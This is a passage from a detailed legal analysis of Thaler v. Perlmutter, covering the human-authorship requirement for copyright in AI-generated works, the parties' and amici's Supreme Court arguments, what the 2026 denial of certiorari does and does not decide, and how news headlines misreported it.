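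CONTU based this partly on what computers could do in the 1970s. The commission wrote that artificial intelligence that could create works independently "has not yet come to pass," and that it had heard the prospect was too speculative to consider. It cited a letter from John McCarthy, who directed Stanford University's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The letter appears to be the laboratory's *Comments on Ownership of Computer Created Works* (1978), dated February 8 of that year. In it McCarthy was less dismissive than CONTU's summary suggests. He thought machines could in principle be creative, though nobody could convincingly claim that any existing machine was significantly creative. He also thought the law should not require creativity at all, because a person who pays to produce a useful computer file deserves protection from copying whether or not the work is creative.

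CONTU's description of computers as inert instruments is of little help with a system that can produce images its operator did not foresee. But CONTU also said that a work qualifies for copyright only if there was at least minimal human creative effort "at the time the work is produced," a principle that does not depend on the technology of its day. Thaler had told the Copyright Office that nobody made any such effort when the machine produced his picture.

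The dates are a more serious problem for the court, since CONTU reported two years after Congress passed the Act. Millett answered that the report reflected the prevailing view in 1976, and that Congress left the authorship provisions alone when it amended the rules on computer programs in 1980. Michael Keplinger's article gives some reason to doubt that the view was settled. Keplinger, CONTU's senior attorney, was writing after the Act had passed, and he still listed "Who is the author of a computer-produced work?" among the questions before the commission. But the candidates he named were all people: the programmer, the compiler of the database and the machine's operator. The record from the 1960s and 1970s shows uncertainty about which person was the author, but no sign that anyone in government wanted to name the machine.

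### The earlier cases

None of the precedents involved an AI system, and in most of them no one claimed that the author was not human.

Howell relied most on *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony*, in which the Supreme Court held in 1884 that Congress could extend copyright to photographs. The Court rejected the objection that a camera only records what is in front of it, because the photographer had first formed a mental picture and then realized it by posing the subject, choosing the costume and draperies, and arranging the light. Howell read this to mean that the photograph qualified because a human had creative control. That is a fair reading, but the justices were deciding how a person can be an author through a machine. They had no occasion to consider a machine working without a person, since nobody in the case had proposed the camera as the author.

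In *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered a book that both its publisher and the person who copied it believed to contain the words of celestial beings. The judges held that copyright does not protect the creations of divine beings, and that "some element of human creativity" was necessary. They found the book's copyright valid because people had shown that creativity in choosing the questions to put to the beings and in selecting and arranging the answers.

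Howell found two similar cases in trial courts. In 2000, a federal judge in New York upheld the copyright in a book based on nearly thirty notebooks of dictation from what the writer believed was a "Voice," because she and two collaborators had revised and edited the notes. In 1941, a writer in California sued over messages that he attributed to a spirit named Phylos the Thibetan. He lost because he did not claim that the defendant, which had copied the messages, had also copied his own style or arrangement. In all of these cases the judges considered what people had added to the words rather than the words' supposed source, but Thaler had told the Copyright Office that he had added nothing.

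In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, refused to recognize copyright in a garden because it owed its form to natural forces, even though an artist had planned the initial arrangement of the plants. The judges cited the principle that "authors of copyrightable works must be human." Millett wrote that the Seventh Circuit had "squarely held" this, which slightly overstates the ruling. The court was deciding whether a human designer had done enough, given how much nature had done, and no one argued that the plants were authors.

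The closest precedent is *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), about photographs that a crested macaque took of itself. The Ninth Circuit held that animals cannot sue under the Copyright Act, partly because words in the Act such as "children" and "widow" imply humanity. Millett later reasoned the same way about machines. But the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether anyone could own a copyright in the photographs, so Millett claimed only that it had "strongly implied" that authors must be human.

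Decisions of the Seventh and Ninth Circuits do not bind the D.C. Circuit, so Millett could have disagreed with them. She had little reason to, because Thaler could not cite any case in which a court had recognized copyright in a work that originated with a non-human. She also suggested that Congress had accepted the human authorship requirement by leaving it in place while courts applied it. This gives her conclusion little extra support, because legislators can fail to amend a statute for many reasons.

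### Why the work-for-hire theory failed

Thaler had used the rule on works made for hire both to claim the copyright himself and to argue that the law already accepts non-human authors, such as companies. Millett answered the second argument with the wording of section 201(b), under which an employer is "considered the author" of what its employees create. She reasoned that if Congress had thought a company could be an author in the ordinary sense, it would have written that the employer *is* the author. "Considered" implies that somebody else created the work, and that the law immediately passes that person's status and rights to the employer.

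Thaler could still reply that the actual creator might be a machine, with its owner "considered the author" in its place. Millett answered with section 102(a), which limits copyright to "original works of authorship." That limit applies to every work, including those made for hire, and she had already concluded that authorship means human authorship. Because Thaler's main argument had failed, the work was not eligible for copyright, and the work-for-hire theory could not make it eligible.

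Howell had reached the same result and also relied on the definition of a work made for hire in section 101. That definition covers what an employee prepares within the scope of "his or her employment," and she thought the pronouns showed that Congress meant human employees. For commissioned works, she gave the Review Board's reason, that a machine cannot make a contract. The contract argument seems stronger than the pronoun argument, because legislators in 1976 would have used those pronouns without thinking about machines.

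### What the D.C. Circuit left undecided

The Copyright Office had argued that the Constitution requires a human author because it empowers Congress to grant exclusive rights to "Authors." Millett did not rule on this, since the Act was enough to decide the case. She quoted a maxim about not deciding more than necessary from a 2004 opinion by John Roberts, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit and now Chief Justice. As things stand, Congress could amend the Act to protect works that no human authored, but it could not use its copyright power to do so if the Constitution required a human author. Millett left Thaler's policy arguments to Congress and the Copyright Office, including his claim that the rule would discourage people from building creative machines. She allowed that humans might one day create machines comparable to Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and thought there would be "time enough"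 to deal with them then.

The court also did not decide whether Thaler himself was the author because he had made and used the machine. In the district court, he argued that the machine was "entirely controlled by" him and operated only at his direction. Howell refused to consider this because it contradicted what he had told the Copyright Office. On appeal, he challenged her refusal in only one sentence of his opening brief, attributing her conclusion to "a misunderstanding of the record below." Millett held that this bare assertion was not enough, so he had waived the argument. CALI's *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a copyright casebook for law students, describes Thaler as "flip-flopping" and approves of Howell's refusal. Thaler lost on this point for procedural reasons, and neither opinion prevents someone with a better record from making the same argument.

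The court also did not decide how much a person may leave to an AI system and still be the author. Millett wrote that the human-authorship requirement does not rule out copyright in works that people make with AI, and requires only that the author be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence." That phrase covers people with very different roles, since one company may build a system that millions of others use. CONTU had been more careful, stating that the author of a computer-made work is the person who employs the computer, and that writing the program does not make someone the author of what it produces. On that view, Thaler's claim would have depended on what he did when the machine made the picture, not on having built the machine.

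*Human Authors at the Center of Copyright?* (2025), a comment on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, called *Thaler v. Perlmutter* "an easy case making good law" but expected the human-authorship requirement to have little practical effect, because an applicant could nominally name a person as the author. Millett's wording can be read that way, but she also noted that the Copyright Office had refused to register AI-generated images in a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, even though the applicant had named a human author. She acknowledged that some people disagreed with such refusals, but she took no side. Disputes over where to draw the line were "neither here nor there," because Thaler had named only the machine.

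## What did each side argue before the Supreme Court?

In his petition to the Supreme Court, Thaler tried to revive the line-drawing disputes that Millett had set aside. Abbott presented the case as a test of whether people who use AI can own what they make with it, while the government described it as a dispute over one unusual application. The two sides also disagreed about what the Copyright Act means, but the justices could decline the case without settling that question, so how each side described the case mattered at least as much as its reading of the law.

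### From petition to denial

Thaler had until August 10, 2025 to file. Chief Justice Roberts extended the deadline by 60 days, and Abbott filed on the last day, October 9. On October 28 the government waived its right to respond, which it often does when it thinks a petition has little chance. According to the SCOTUSblog docket, the petition went to the justices on November 25, and the Court asked the government for a response the next day.

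By custom, the Court asks the other side to respond before granting a petition, and a single justice can prompt the request. The request in Thaler's case therefore meant that the Court could still grant his petition and that someone there thought it deserved further consideration. The patent law blog Patently-O wrote in *"Anonymous Work" and the AI Author Fight* (2026) that such requests are often "early signals of the Court's interest." But the Court denies most petitions for which it requests a response.

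The government got an extra month to write its opposition, and Abbott replied on February 9, 2026, three weeks before the denial.

### What the two questions would have covered

Abbott took the word "traditional" in his question from the Copyright Office, which refuses to register a work if a machine produced its "traditional elements of authorship." His question also covered people who shape a picture in untraditional ways, such as by refining a long series of prompts, so a ruling for Thaler could have helped many people who use AI. The government's question excluded them because it was about an image with no identified human author.

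Elsewhere in the petition, Abbott described the issue differently, as whether "a work generated using AI can be owned" and as whether a machine's owner, user or developer owns its output. These versions of the question required different arguments. If Thaler was the author because of how he built or ran the machine, the picture had a human author and he had no reason to attack the human-authorship requirement. Otherwise, he needed the justices to accept the machine as an author. Sauer and colleagues relied on what Thaler had told the Copyright Office, and argued that the case raised only whether a machine can be an author.

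### Authors that are not people

Abbott began by noting that section 102(a) of the Act protects "original works of authorship" without mentioning humans, while section 102(b) expressly excludes ideas, procedures, systems and the like. He inferred that Congress would have expressly excluded the work of machines if it had wanted to. This inference is weak because section 102(b) is about which parts of a work copyright covers, not who can be an author.

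Thaler's argument was stronger on companies and governments, which the law has long treated as authors. Millett had answered that an employer is only "considered the author" of what its employees create. Patently-O's *Human Authorship Requirement for AI-Generated Works* (2025) pointed out a tension between that answer and her argument that copyright law assumes authors have lifespans and heirs, since an employer can be a company, which has neither.

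In the *Reply Brief in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Abbott cited two definitions from section 101 that he had not argued from in the petition. One defines a "United States work," a term from the rule on registering before suing, and refers to works whose authors are "legal entities with headquarters in" the United States. Here Congress called companies authors without using the word "considered," something Millett had said it was careful not to do.

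Abbott's quotation omits the part of the definition that limits the phrase about legal entities to audiovisual works, such as films, which companies usually own as works made for hire. The best answer to him is that section 201(b) makes the employer the author "for purposes of this title," meaning the whole Act, so another section that refers to a film company as an author may just be applying that rule.

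Abbott quoted the other definition, of an "anonymous work," as "a work ... of which no natural person is identified as ..." He argued that if Congress had meant only people who hide their names, it would have said so. But his ellipsis omits the words "on the copies or phonorecords." The definition concerns whose name appears on the copies, so a novel published without a name on it qualifies even though a person wrote it. Section 302(c) also counts against him, because it bases the copyright's length on the author's life if someone later reveals an anonymous author's identity in the Copyright Office's records. This suggests that Congress had unnamed human authors in mind.

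Even so, the phrase "natural person" is awkward for the government. If every author were a human being, Congress would not have needed the word "natural." It probably included the word because companies can count as authors too. The two definitions are good evidence that Millett claimed too much about how Congress used the word "author." They help Thaler much less, because a machine is not a legal entity and Congress wrote no rule that treats it as one. The definitions came up only after the government had filed its only brief, so it did not answer them, and the lower courts' opinions do not discuss either one.

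Abbott also relied on *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a case about a sculpture commissioned by an advocacy group for homeless people. The Supreme Court decided that the sculptor was not the group's employee but left open whether the group was a joint author, which suggests that an organization can be an author even outside the rule on works made for hire. But the group could contribute only through its human members. The government quoted the same opinion for the general rule that an author is "the person who translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression."

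Abbott also tried to answer the objection that a machine cannot be an employee. In *Horror Inc. v. Miller* (2021), a federal appeals court held that "employee" can mean one thing in the Copyright Act and another in labor law. Abbott argued that the Creativity Machine could therefore be an employee for copyright purposes alone, since Thaler had total control over it. But the worker in *Horror* was a human screenwriter, and the court decided that he was not an employee. The government answered, much as the Review Board had, that a machine cannot make a contract.

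### Does it matter how a work was made?

Abbott accused the Copyright Office of "policing methods of creation." He relied on *Star Athletica v. Varsity Brands* (2017), a dispute over the stripes and chevrons on cheerleading uniforms. Copyright does not protect useful articles such as clothes, but it can protect decoration that one can imagine separately from them. The Supreme Court held that judges applying this test should look at how the design appears and ignore "the creator's design methods, purposes, and reasons." Abbott conceded that the Court was interpreting specific language about useful articles, but thought the principle should apply to any artwork.

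The government answered that a test for separating decoration from clothing cannot determine whether a machine is an author. That seems right, and Abbott's broader principle conflicts with the rule that an author must create a work independently. If one photographer takes a picture and another copies it, the two photographs may look identical, but only the first photographer has a copyright. A court must ask how each photograph was made to tell who that is.

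Abbott claimed that *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, the 1884 case on photographs, also ignored the means of production, but the Court in that case looked closely at what the photographer had done. Abbott's reply also quotes the opinion as if the justices had protected the photograph despite its being a "mere mechanical reproduction" of an object. Those words come from the justices' summary of the objection to protecting photographs. They said the objection might be true of ordinary photographs, but did not decide whether copyright protects those.

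His argument from later photography cases is better. Courts have protected pictures that depended a good deal on luck, and one judge called being in the right place at the right moment "originality in timing." In a 2020 case, a media company argued that an amateur's photograph of a terrorism suspect's arrest involved no creative choice. The judge found enough creativity in the photographer's choice of when to take it. Abbott also cited *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), in which Judge Jerome Frank considered an artist who accidentally departs from the original while copying a painting, perhaps because a clap of thunder makes the artist's hand jump. Frank wrote that the artist "may adopt it as his and copyright it."

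Abbott concluded that if Thaler took photographs at random all day, he would be the author of every one, and that the Office had no principled reason to demand more control from someone using AI. This is his strongest argument against the Office's treatment of people who use AI, since an artist can lack control over an image made with either a camera or AI. The government answered that nobody in the photography cases had named the camera as the author. In each case a person claimed the picture, and in most the court pointed to choices that person had made. The answer defeats Thaler's own case because, even under Frank's rule, someone has to adopt the accident as their own work, and Thaler had credited the picture to the machine.

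### Owning the machine

As an alternative, Abbott argued from accession, the rule that gives the owner of a cow its calf. His other examples included new land that a river deposits along its bank, and interest, which belongs to whoever owns the money that earned it. He also cited a sixth-century Irish king who is said to have ruled, "to every cow belongs her calf, therefore to every book belongs its copy." The reported ruling favored the owner of a book over someone who had copied it, and did not address whether anyone could own rights in a work that had no author.

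The government said that Thaler had failed to preserve this argument in the lower courts, and that it was wrong anyway. Under section 202 of the Act, owning a copyright is distinct from owning any object that embodies the work. If the Creativity Machine had printed the picture, Thaler might own the paper, just as someone who buys a painting owns the canvas, but neither of them gets the copyright that way. Thaler's argument here is probably his weakest because, as Howell had said, a copyright has to exist before anyone can own it.

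### Agencies, silence and new technology

Abbott complained that the Copyright Office had never defined the "traditional elements of authorship." He traced the phrase to the Register's annual report for 1965 and pointed out that the Office had never put its test through the public comment process that agencies use to make binding rules. In his reply, he argued that courts should not treat Congress's silence as approval of the Office's view, especially after *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision that requires judges to interpret statutes for themselves.

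*Loper Bright* did not help Thaler much, because Millett had interpreted the statute herself and had not deferred to the Copyright Office. For the same reason, flaws in how the Office adopted its test would not have changed the result. The government cited *Bragdon v. Abbott* (1998) to support Millett's presumption that Congress had kept the settled meaning of "author".

Abbott's stronger precedent was again *Reid*, in which the Court refused to assume that Congress had silently adopted earlier rulings about who was an employee, because silence is "just that—silence." He could also argue that Congress had little to approve, since the Office had published no refusal of an AI-generated work before Thaler's. But the Court in *Reid* then gave "employee" its settled legal meaning, so the case supports the government if "author" had a settled meaning too.

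He also urged the justices to read the Act "in the light of drastic technological change," a phrase from *Fortnightly v. United Artists* (1968). The case is an odd choice for him because the Court declined to extend copyright owners' control over a new technology, holding that cable television systems did not infringe copyright by carrying broadcasts to their customers. Millett had cited the same opinion to support the point that adapting copyright to new technology is Congress's job.

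### The outside briefs

People and groups with no stake in a case can file an amicus curiae ("friend of the court") brief. Thaler's petition drew three, and the filers wanted quite different things.

Fourteen professors, researchers and attorneys, including Yanisky-Ravid and Lessig, supported Thaler in *Brief of Amici Curiae*. They mostly argued that refusing copyright would harm the economy and small creators. On the law, they compared an AI system to an employee, and its owner or user to the employer who owns the employee's work. They also pointed out that copyright protects improvised jazz and wildlife photography, though nobody can predict how either will turn out. Like Abbott's argument from photography, that is a fair criticism of the Copyright Office's emphasis on control, but the jazz player and the photographer both claim to be authors.

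They also argued that a machine could count as an author if it did the "lion's share" of the creative work. They relied on *Rearden v. Disney*, a 2018 trial court decision about motion-capture software, under which the copyright in a program might extend to what the program produces. That would benefit the person who wrote the program without making the program an author. The brief also stated that there appeared to be no American case that had protected a work made using AI. The government later told the Court that the Copyright Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material between March 2023 and January 2025, though the Office makes applicants exclude the AI-generated parts from their claims.

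Two conservative organizations, Phyllis Schlafly Eagles and Eagle Forum Education & Legal Defense Fund, also filed in support of Thaler, but only because they wanted the Court to take the case. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Phyllis Schlafly Eagles*, Schlafly (2025) asked the justices to decide whether the Constitution itself requires a human author. The D.C. Circuit had left that question open, and Schlafly feared that lobbyists would persuade Congress to change the human-authorship rule. He warned that investors who held copyrights in AI output could overwhelm the courts with automatically generated lawsuits, each seeking up to $150,000 per work.

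Schlafly's model was *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), in which the Court held that the Constitution requires originality. He acknowledged "strong arguments on both sides" but clearly hoped for a ruling that authors must be human. He was therefore asking the Court to hear Thaler's appeal and quite possibly to rule against Thaler on broader grounds. The justices had reason to hesitate, because they prefer to review issues that a lower court has already decided. Schlafly suggested that they could send the case back so that a lower court could decide the issue first.

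Lea Bishop, a law professor, supported neither side in her *Brief of Professor Lea Bishop as Amicus Curiae* (2026). She considered machine authorship an easy question because only legal persons can hold property. She argued that generative AI is ordinary software and that its users author what it produces. *Feist* requires only a "creative spark," and in her view even the prompt "image of a leather tome" provides one. She cited decisions that protected the screen displays of video games, and a 2008 opinion on digital models of cars by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice. She also wanted the Copyright Office to return to its old "rule of doubt," under which it registered borderline works and left hard questions to judges.

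Bishop's approach would have helped far more people than Thaler's. But the designers of a video game decide what its images will look like, so the court rulings on video games do not show that a short prompt makes someone the author of a detailed picture. Thaler also had not told the Copyright Office about any prompt, so the justices had none to examine for a spark of creativity.

The justices may never have considered Lea Bishop's brief. The Clerk's Office did not accept it on January 26 because the government's extra time did not apply to someone who supported neither party. In *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Professor Lea Bishop*, Bishop (2026) asked to file late, arguing that the Court's request for a response showed it wanted more briefing. She also described her brief as the first analysis in the case to take account of *Loper Bright*, although the D.C. Circuit had cited that decision.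 The docket lists her brief as "submitted" on March 8, six days after the Court denied the petition.

### The request to wait

Three weeks after filing the petition, Thaler's side asked the Court to hold it until the justices decided two cases about the president's power to dismiss officials (Abbott, 2025, *Request to Hold Petition for Certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter*). The first, *Blanche v. Perlmutter*, concerned the Register of Copyrights, who had sued to keep her job. The Trump administration had dismissed her in May 2025, a day after the Copyright Office released a draft report on training AI systems with copyrighted works. The second, *Trump v. Slaughter*, concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

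Abbott wrote that Perlmutter's dismissal seemed to be connected to her position on copyright for works created by AI. He suggested that if she lost her job, the Office's policy might change and the proper opponent might become unclear. The request was hard to reconcile with the petition's claim that the creative and AI industries "cannot wait" for an answer. The letter also conflated Thaler's case, which was about who, if anyone, owns what AI systems produce, with recent rulings on fair use, which concern what AI companies may copy to train those systems.

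The government replied in a footnote that neither case could affect whether the Review Board's decision was correct, because the Board had made its final decision in February 2022, years before either dispute arose. This answer seems sufficient whoever won those cases. Thaler had sued the Copyright Office as well as its head, and when an official leaves office, the successor automatically becomes a party. The administration also showed no sign of wanting a different policy on authorship. Its Solicitor General signed the brief defending the refusal, and the brief cited the Part 2 report, which the Office had published under Perlmutter. The docket lists Abbott's letter as received but shows no ruling on it.

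### Was this the right case?

The Supreme Court chooses most of its cases, and it often takes one because federal appeals courts disagree on a legal question. The government pointed out that no appeals court had accepted a non-human author and that several had refused to. Abbott answered that there could hardly be a conflict yet, since nobody had brought such a challenge before. He instead cited a conflict with other countries, naming Britain and China. But foreign courts apply their own statutes, so the justices could not resolve that conflict by interpreting the American statute.

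The justices also look for a good "vehicle," meaning a case whose facts and history let them decide the legal question without first resolving other disputes. Abbott called Thaler's case ideal because the record was short, nobody disputed the facts, and Thaler had openly disclaimed a traditional author's role, so the Court would not have to work out how much the person and the machine had each contributed. Bishop agreed and compared it with *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a pending Colorado case in which an artist had used more than 600 prompts. She worried that so many prompts would tempt judges to reward effort when the law requires only creativity.

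The government argued that the same record was the reason to refuse the case. Thaler had disclaimed the kind of contribution that the Copyright Office accepts in other applications, it said, so a decision about him would not resolve anything for people who do contribute. Abbott objected that the words "without any creative contribution from a human actor" were the Office's, not Thaler's, and that Thaler had disclaimed only "traditional" authorship. The Office did write those words, but Abbott had reported in his own petition, without objecting, that the Office "accepted" this account of how the picture was made.

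Abbott also told the justices that Thaler had consistently claimed to be an author through his indirect creative contributions, including when he asked the Office to reconsider. Thaler had told the Office that he was the machine's user and programmer, but he offered this as a reason he should own the copyright. In the pages of its opinion that Abbott cited, the D.C. Circuit wrote that Thaler argued "for the first time" in the district court that he had directed the machine.

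The simple record was an advantage for deciding whether a machine can be an author. But to explain why the case was urgent, Abbott pointed to the Colorado artist and the creator of *Zarya of the Dawn*, who had each written hundreds of prompts and still failed to register their images. He acknowledged that their involvement went "far beyond" Thaler's. The justices could have ruled for or against Thaler without deciding whether such artists are authors. Any justice who wanted to settle that question had good reason to wait for a case like *Allen*, in which a person claims to be the author.

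## What does a denial of certiorari decide, and how was this one reported?

The Supreme Court's order of March 2 gave no reasons for refusing to hear Thaler's case, as is usual, so nobody outside the Court knows whether any justice passed it over to wait for a better one. According to the Court's web page *Orders of the Court* (2026), unsigned orders dispose of the "vast majority" of cases, for example by denying certiorari without comment. Even so, several news outlets reported that the justices had ruled on AI art.

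### Four votes

The Court grants certiorari if at least four of the nine justices vote to hear a case. A denial shows only that fewer than four did, not how each justice voted or why. Three justices may have thought the lower court was wrong, or all nine may have thought so but considered the case unimportant or badly suited to settling the question.

Another case the Court turned away on March 2 illustrates this. In *Johnson v. High Desert State Prison*, prisoners who had sued together wanted to share a single $350 filing fee. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, called the lower court's ruling against them "likely incorrect" and wrote that the appeals courts were divided on the question, according to *Court turns down several cases, including on filing fees for indigent prisoners* (Howe, 2026). Justice Elena Kagan also wanted to hear the case, but that made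 only three of the four votes needed, so the ruling remains in force.

*Supreme Court Declines Case About Copyrights for Material Created by AI* (Vadum, 2026) noted that no justice publicly dissented in Thaler's case. Some justices may still have voted to hear it, since they need not disclose their votes. The blog post *Supreme Court denies cert in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) called the denial "a bit of a surprise" because the Court had asked the government to respond.

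Thaler's petition had poor odds. The Harvard Law Review's *The Statistics* (2025) reports that the Court agreed to hear 68 of the 4,021 petitions it considered in the term that began in October 2024, or 1.7 percent. Most came from people who could not afford the filing fee, and the Court granted only 4 of those 2,652. It granted 64 of the 1,369 petitions from petitioners who paid the fee, as Thaler did, or 4.7 percent. The rate was somewhat higher for petitions that, like Thaler's, came from civil suits in the D.C. Circuit involving the federal government. U.S. Courts' *Table B-2* (2025) lists 36 of these that ended in the year to September 2025, and the justices granted three.

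The Court's Rule 10, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court Rule 10*, allows review "only for compelling reasons" and lists disagreements between courts first. Mayer Brown's *Opposing Certiorari in the US Supreme Court* (1999), a guide for lawyers opposing review, sorts most successful petitions into three groups: those where lower courts disagree about federal law, those where the decision below conflicts with a Supreme Court precedent, and those that squarely present an important federal question with significant practical consequences. Most petitions fail because they don't fit any of these groups well enough. Thaler could not point to a disagreement among American courts, and the government had argued that his case was too unusual to resolve anything for other people who use AI. Either could explain the denial, but that is a guess.

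### What justices have written about denials

A denial of certiorari "imports no expression of opinion upon the merits of the case," as the Supreme Court wrote in 1923 and Justice Felix Frankfurter repeated in 1950. Earlier that year, when the Court declined to review a dispute over radio broadcasts about a murder suspect, Frankfurter had listed reasons for a denial that are unrelated to which side is right. A petition may arrive too late, the record may be unclear, or the justices may want lower courts to explore the issue first.

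In 1952, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rosenberg v. United States*, the espionage case of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, he complained that misconception about denials "persists despite repeated attempts at explanation." In 1956, in the Court's *Sheppard v. State of Ohio*, he added that others besides the public made the same mistake.

The Sheppard case later proved him right. Samuel Sheppard was an Ohio doctor convicted of murdering his wife, and in 1956 the justices declined to review the conviction. His case returned to them ten years later in a different proceeding, and they held that publicity had made his trial unfair. It would have been a mistake to read the 1956 denial as approval of the trial.

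Some justices have doubted that a denial means nothing. In *Singleton v. Commissioner*, a 1978 tax case, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote separately about what a denial signifies. Justice Harry Blackmun replied in a footnote that Justice Robert Jackson had answered Stevens 25 years earlier. Jackson had argued that legal theory cannot treat a denial as meaningless when it ends most cases in practice. He meant that a denial has consequences for the parties, and he agreed that it sets no precedent for anyone else.

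### Who has to follow which ruling

Thaler's copyright application remains refused, and Baker Botts points out that he has no further appeal. The Court's March 2 denial did not change the law for anyone else.

The D.C. Circuit's decision binds later panels of that court and the one federal trial court below it, in Washington. Those judges must hold that a machine cannot be an author under the 1976 Act, unless the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court overrules the decision or Congress amends the Act. Millett had to decide only whether a machine can be the author of a work, so a later panel would not have to follow her more general remarks about people who create with AI.

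The Copyright Office applies the human-authorship requirement to applications from the whole country, so in practice its rule reaches much further than the D.C. Circuit's. The Office does not need the Supreme Court's denial to do this, since it had already refused Thaler's application on the same ground in 2019.

Other federal appeals courts can disagree with the D.C. Circuit, and so can the trial courts below them if their own appeals court has not settled the point. In patent law, the Federal Circuit's ruling against DABUS effectively applies nationwide, but no single appeals court hears all copyright cases. An infringement suit in Los Angeles goes on appeal to the Ninth Circuit, and one in Manhattan goes to the Second. Applicants refused by the Copyright Office can also sue it outside Washington. The artist in *Allen v. Perlmutter* sued in Colorado, where federal appeals go to the Tenth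 Circuit.

Another appeals court probably would not accept a machine as an author, because the Seventh and Ninth Circuits have already leaned against nonhuman authorship in cases about a garden and a monkey. If one did, it would create the kind of conflict that Rule 10 lists first, and the Supreme Court would have a much stronger reason to hear the case. The denial in *Thaler* would not prevent it from doing so. Morgan Lewis, in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026), told clients that the justices could still take up the human-authorship requirement in a future case.

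### Twenty headlines

A sample of 20 headlines gives a rough idea of how the news reached the public. Most came from five web and news searches on December 6, 2026, and the rest came from earlier reading. The sample includes no more than one headline per publisher and leaves out law firms, forums, blogs and reposts. One search included the word "rules," so the sample almost certainly exaggerates how common that wording was.

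| What the headline reports | Typical wording | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The Court refused to hear the case | "declines to hear," "won't review," "denies petition" | 6 |
| The Court left a ruling in place | "lets stand," "leaves in place" | 3 |
| AI art can't have copyright, and the Court refused to review that rule | "can't be copyrighted," then "declines to review" | 3 |
| The Court ruled on or confirmed something | "rules," "just ruled," "just confirmed" | 6 |
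| Unclear | "doesn't care," "denies ... claim" | 2 |

Reuters and the legal news service MLex both reported that the Court had refused to hear the case. UKSG's *US Supreme Court declines to hear dispute over copyrights for AI-generated material* (2026) carries the headline and opening paragraphs of the Reuters story. Ritti's (2026) headline for MLex was *US Supreme Court won't review human authorship copyright rule for AI works*.

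Six headlines in the sample reported a ruling or confirmation. NewsBytes used "rules," as did ArtDependence's *U.S. Supreme Court rules AI cannot hold Copyrights* (2026). The German advertising magazine W&V put "Urteil" (judgment) above *Warum KI niemals träumt* (2026), a column about why AI never dreams. A marketing article by Webber (2026), *The Supreme Court Just Confirmed AI Images Can't Be Owned*, came out in June, more than three months after the denial. At least two Montana newspapers, the Montana Standard and the Ravalli Republic, published it on their websites as provided content, but it counts as one headline in the sample.

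Unfortunately, most of the six were written for people who make or sell creative work, the readers with the most reason to care what the law is. But PetaPixel, which covers photography, correctly reported that the Court had declined the case, and so did Schonauer (2026) in *State of the Art*, a column for professional photographers.

A headline is also an imperfect guide to the article under it. Despite its title, No Film School's *The Supreme Court Just Ruled on AI Art* (2026) reports that the Court "officially declined to hear" the case. Mills (2026) has an accurate headline, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright Claims*, but its summary for search engines has the Supreme Court "affirm" that only human-created content can have copyright. To affirm a decision is to review it and uphold it. The D.C. Circuit did that with Howell's ruling, but the Supreme Court declined to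 review the D.C. Circuit's decision.

### Treating the refusal as a ruling

The Supreme Court has not decided whether a machine can be an author, but ArtDependence's article opens by saying that the Court "has ruled" that AI cannot legally hold copyrights. Suppose a designer in Los Angeles lets an AI system produce a fabric pattern with no human involvement, the Copyright Office refuses to register it, and a competitor copies it. If the designer sued, they might well lose, but the judge would have to interpret the Copyright Act under Ninth Circuit precedent, and the competitor's lawyer could not cite a Supreme Court decision on the question. A reader of the article would instead conclude that the lawsuit was hopeless because the Supreme Court had already decided the question.

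ArtDependence's word "hold" is a separate mistake, since Thaler wanted to own the copyright himself.

The W&V column, written by the head of a group of marketing agencies, goes further and describes the justices' reasoning as brief and unmistakable: where there is no human creator, there is no copyright. The justices gave no reasoning, though this is a fair summary of what the D.C. Circuit held.

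Better-informed writers have made the same mistake in milder forms, so Frankfurter's remark about who misunderstands denials still seems true after seventy years. Bomboy ended his otherwise careful account for the National Constitution Center by writing that the Supreme Court "agreed with" the government and the D.C. Circuit by denying the appeal. *SCOTUS Rejects Thaler's Appeal*, an article in a Syracuse University journal, calls the refusal "more of a reaffirmation" that intellectual property law protects human creativity.

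### Stretching the case to all AI art

The other common error is to overstate what the case covered. The courts decided only that a work with no human author cannot have copyright. The phrase "AI-generated art" can mean a picture a machine made entirely by itself, but many readers will take it to include anything made with Midjourney, Photoshop's AI features or similar tools.

Slashdot, a discussion site for technology news, reported the denial under the headline *AI-Generated Art Can't Be Copyrighted After Supreme Court Declines To Review the Rule* (2026), which describes the Court's action correctly. One of the most highly rated comments asked whether AI-generated adverts and sections of films therefore had no copyright, so that the commenter could "just take them." Taking such an advert could be expensive, because it may also have a script, music and editing by people, all of which copyright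 can still protect after Thaler's case.

Engadget's *The Supreme Court doesn't care if you want to copyright your AI-generated art* makes this error even though it correctly reports that the Court declined the case and that the lower court's decision stands. It says the artwork was generated "with the help of AI," but Thaler's case rested on the claim that the machine made it without his help. The three headlines that begin with a flat statement about AI art, including downthetubes' *AI-generated art can't be copyrighted*, have the same problem.

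Some articles made both errors. No Film School warned people who spend time on Midjourney prompts that, according to the Court, they don't own a work "if a human didn't make it." De Boer (2026) told readers in *Why AI-Generated Art Can't Be Copyrighted, According to the Supreme Court* that their own AI-generated artworks can't have copyright and that the Court had "made that official." Whether writing prompts can make someone an author is disputed, and neither the D.C. Circuit nor the Supreme Court answered that question in Thaler's case.

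Particle.news' *Supreme Court Leaves In Place Rulings That AI-Only Art Lacks Copyright* (2026) avoids this error with one word, "only." Webber's article came close to avoiding it, since the description beneath the headline refers to "purely AI-generated images," but the headline leaves out "purely."

### What the loose headlines get right

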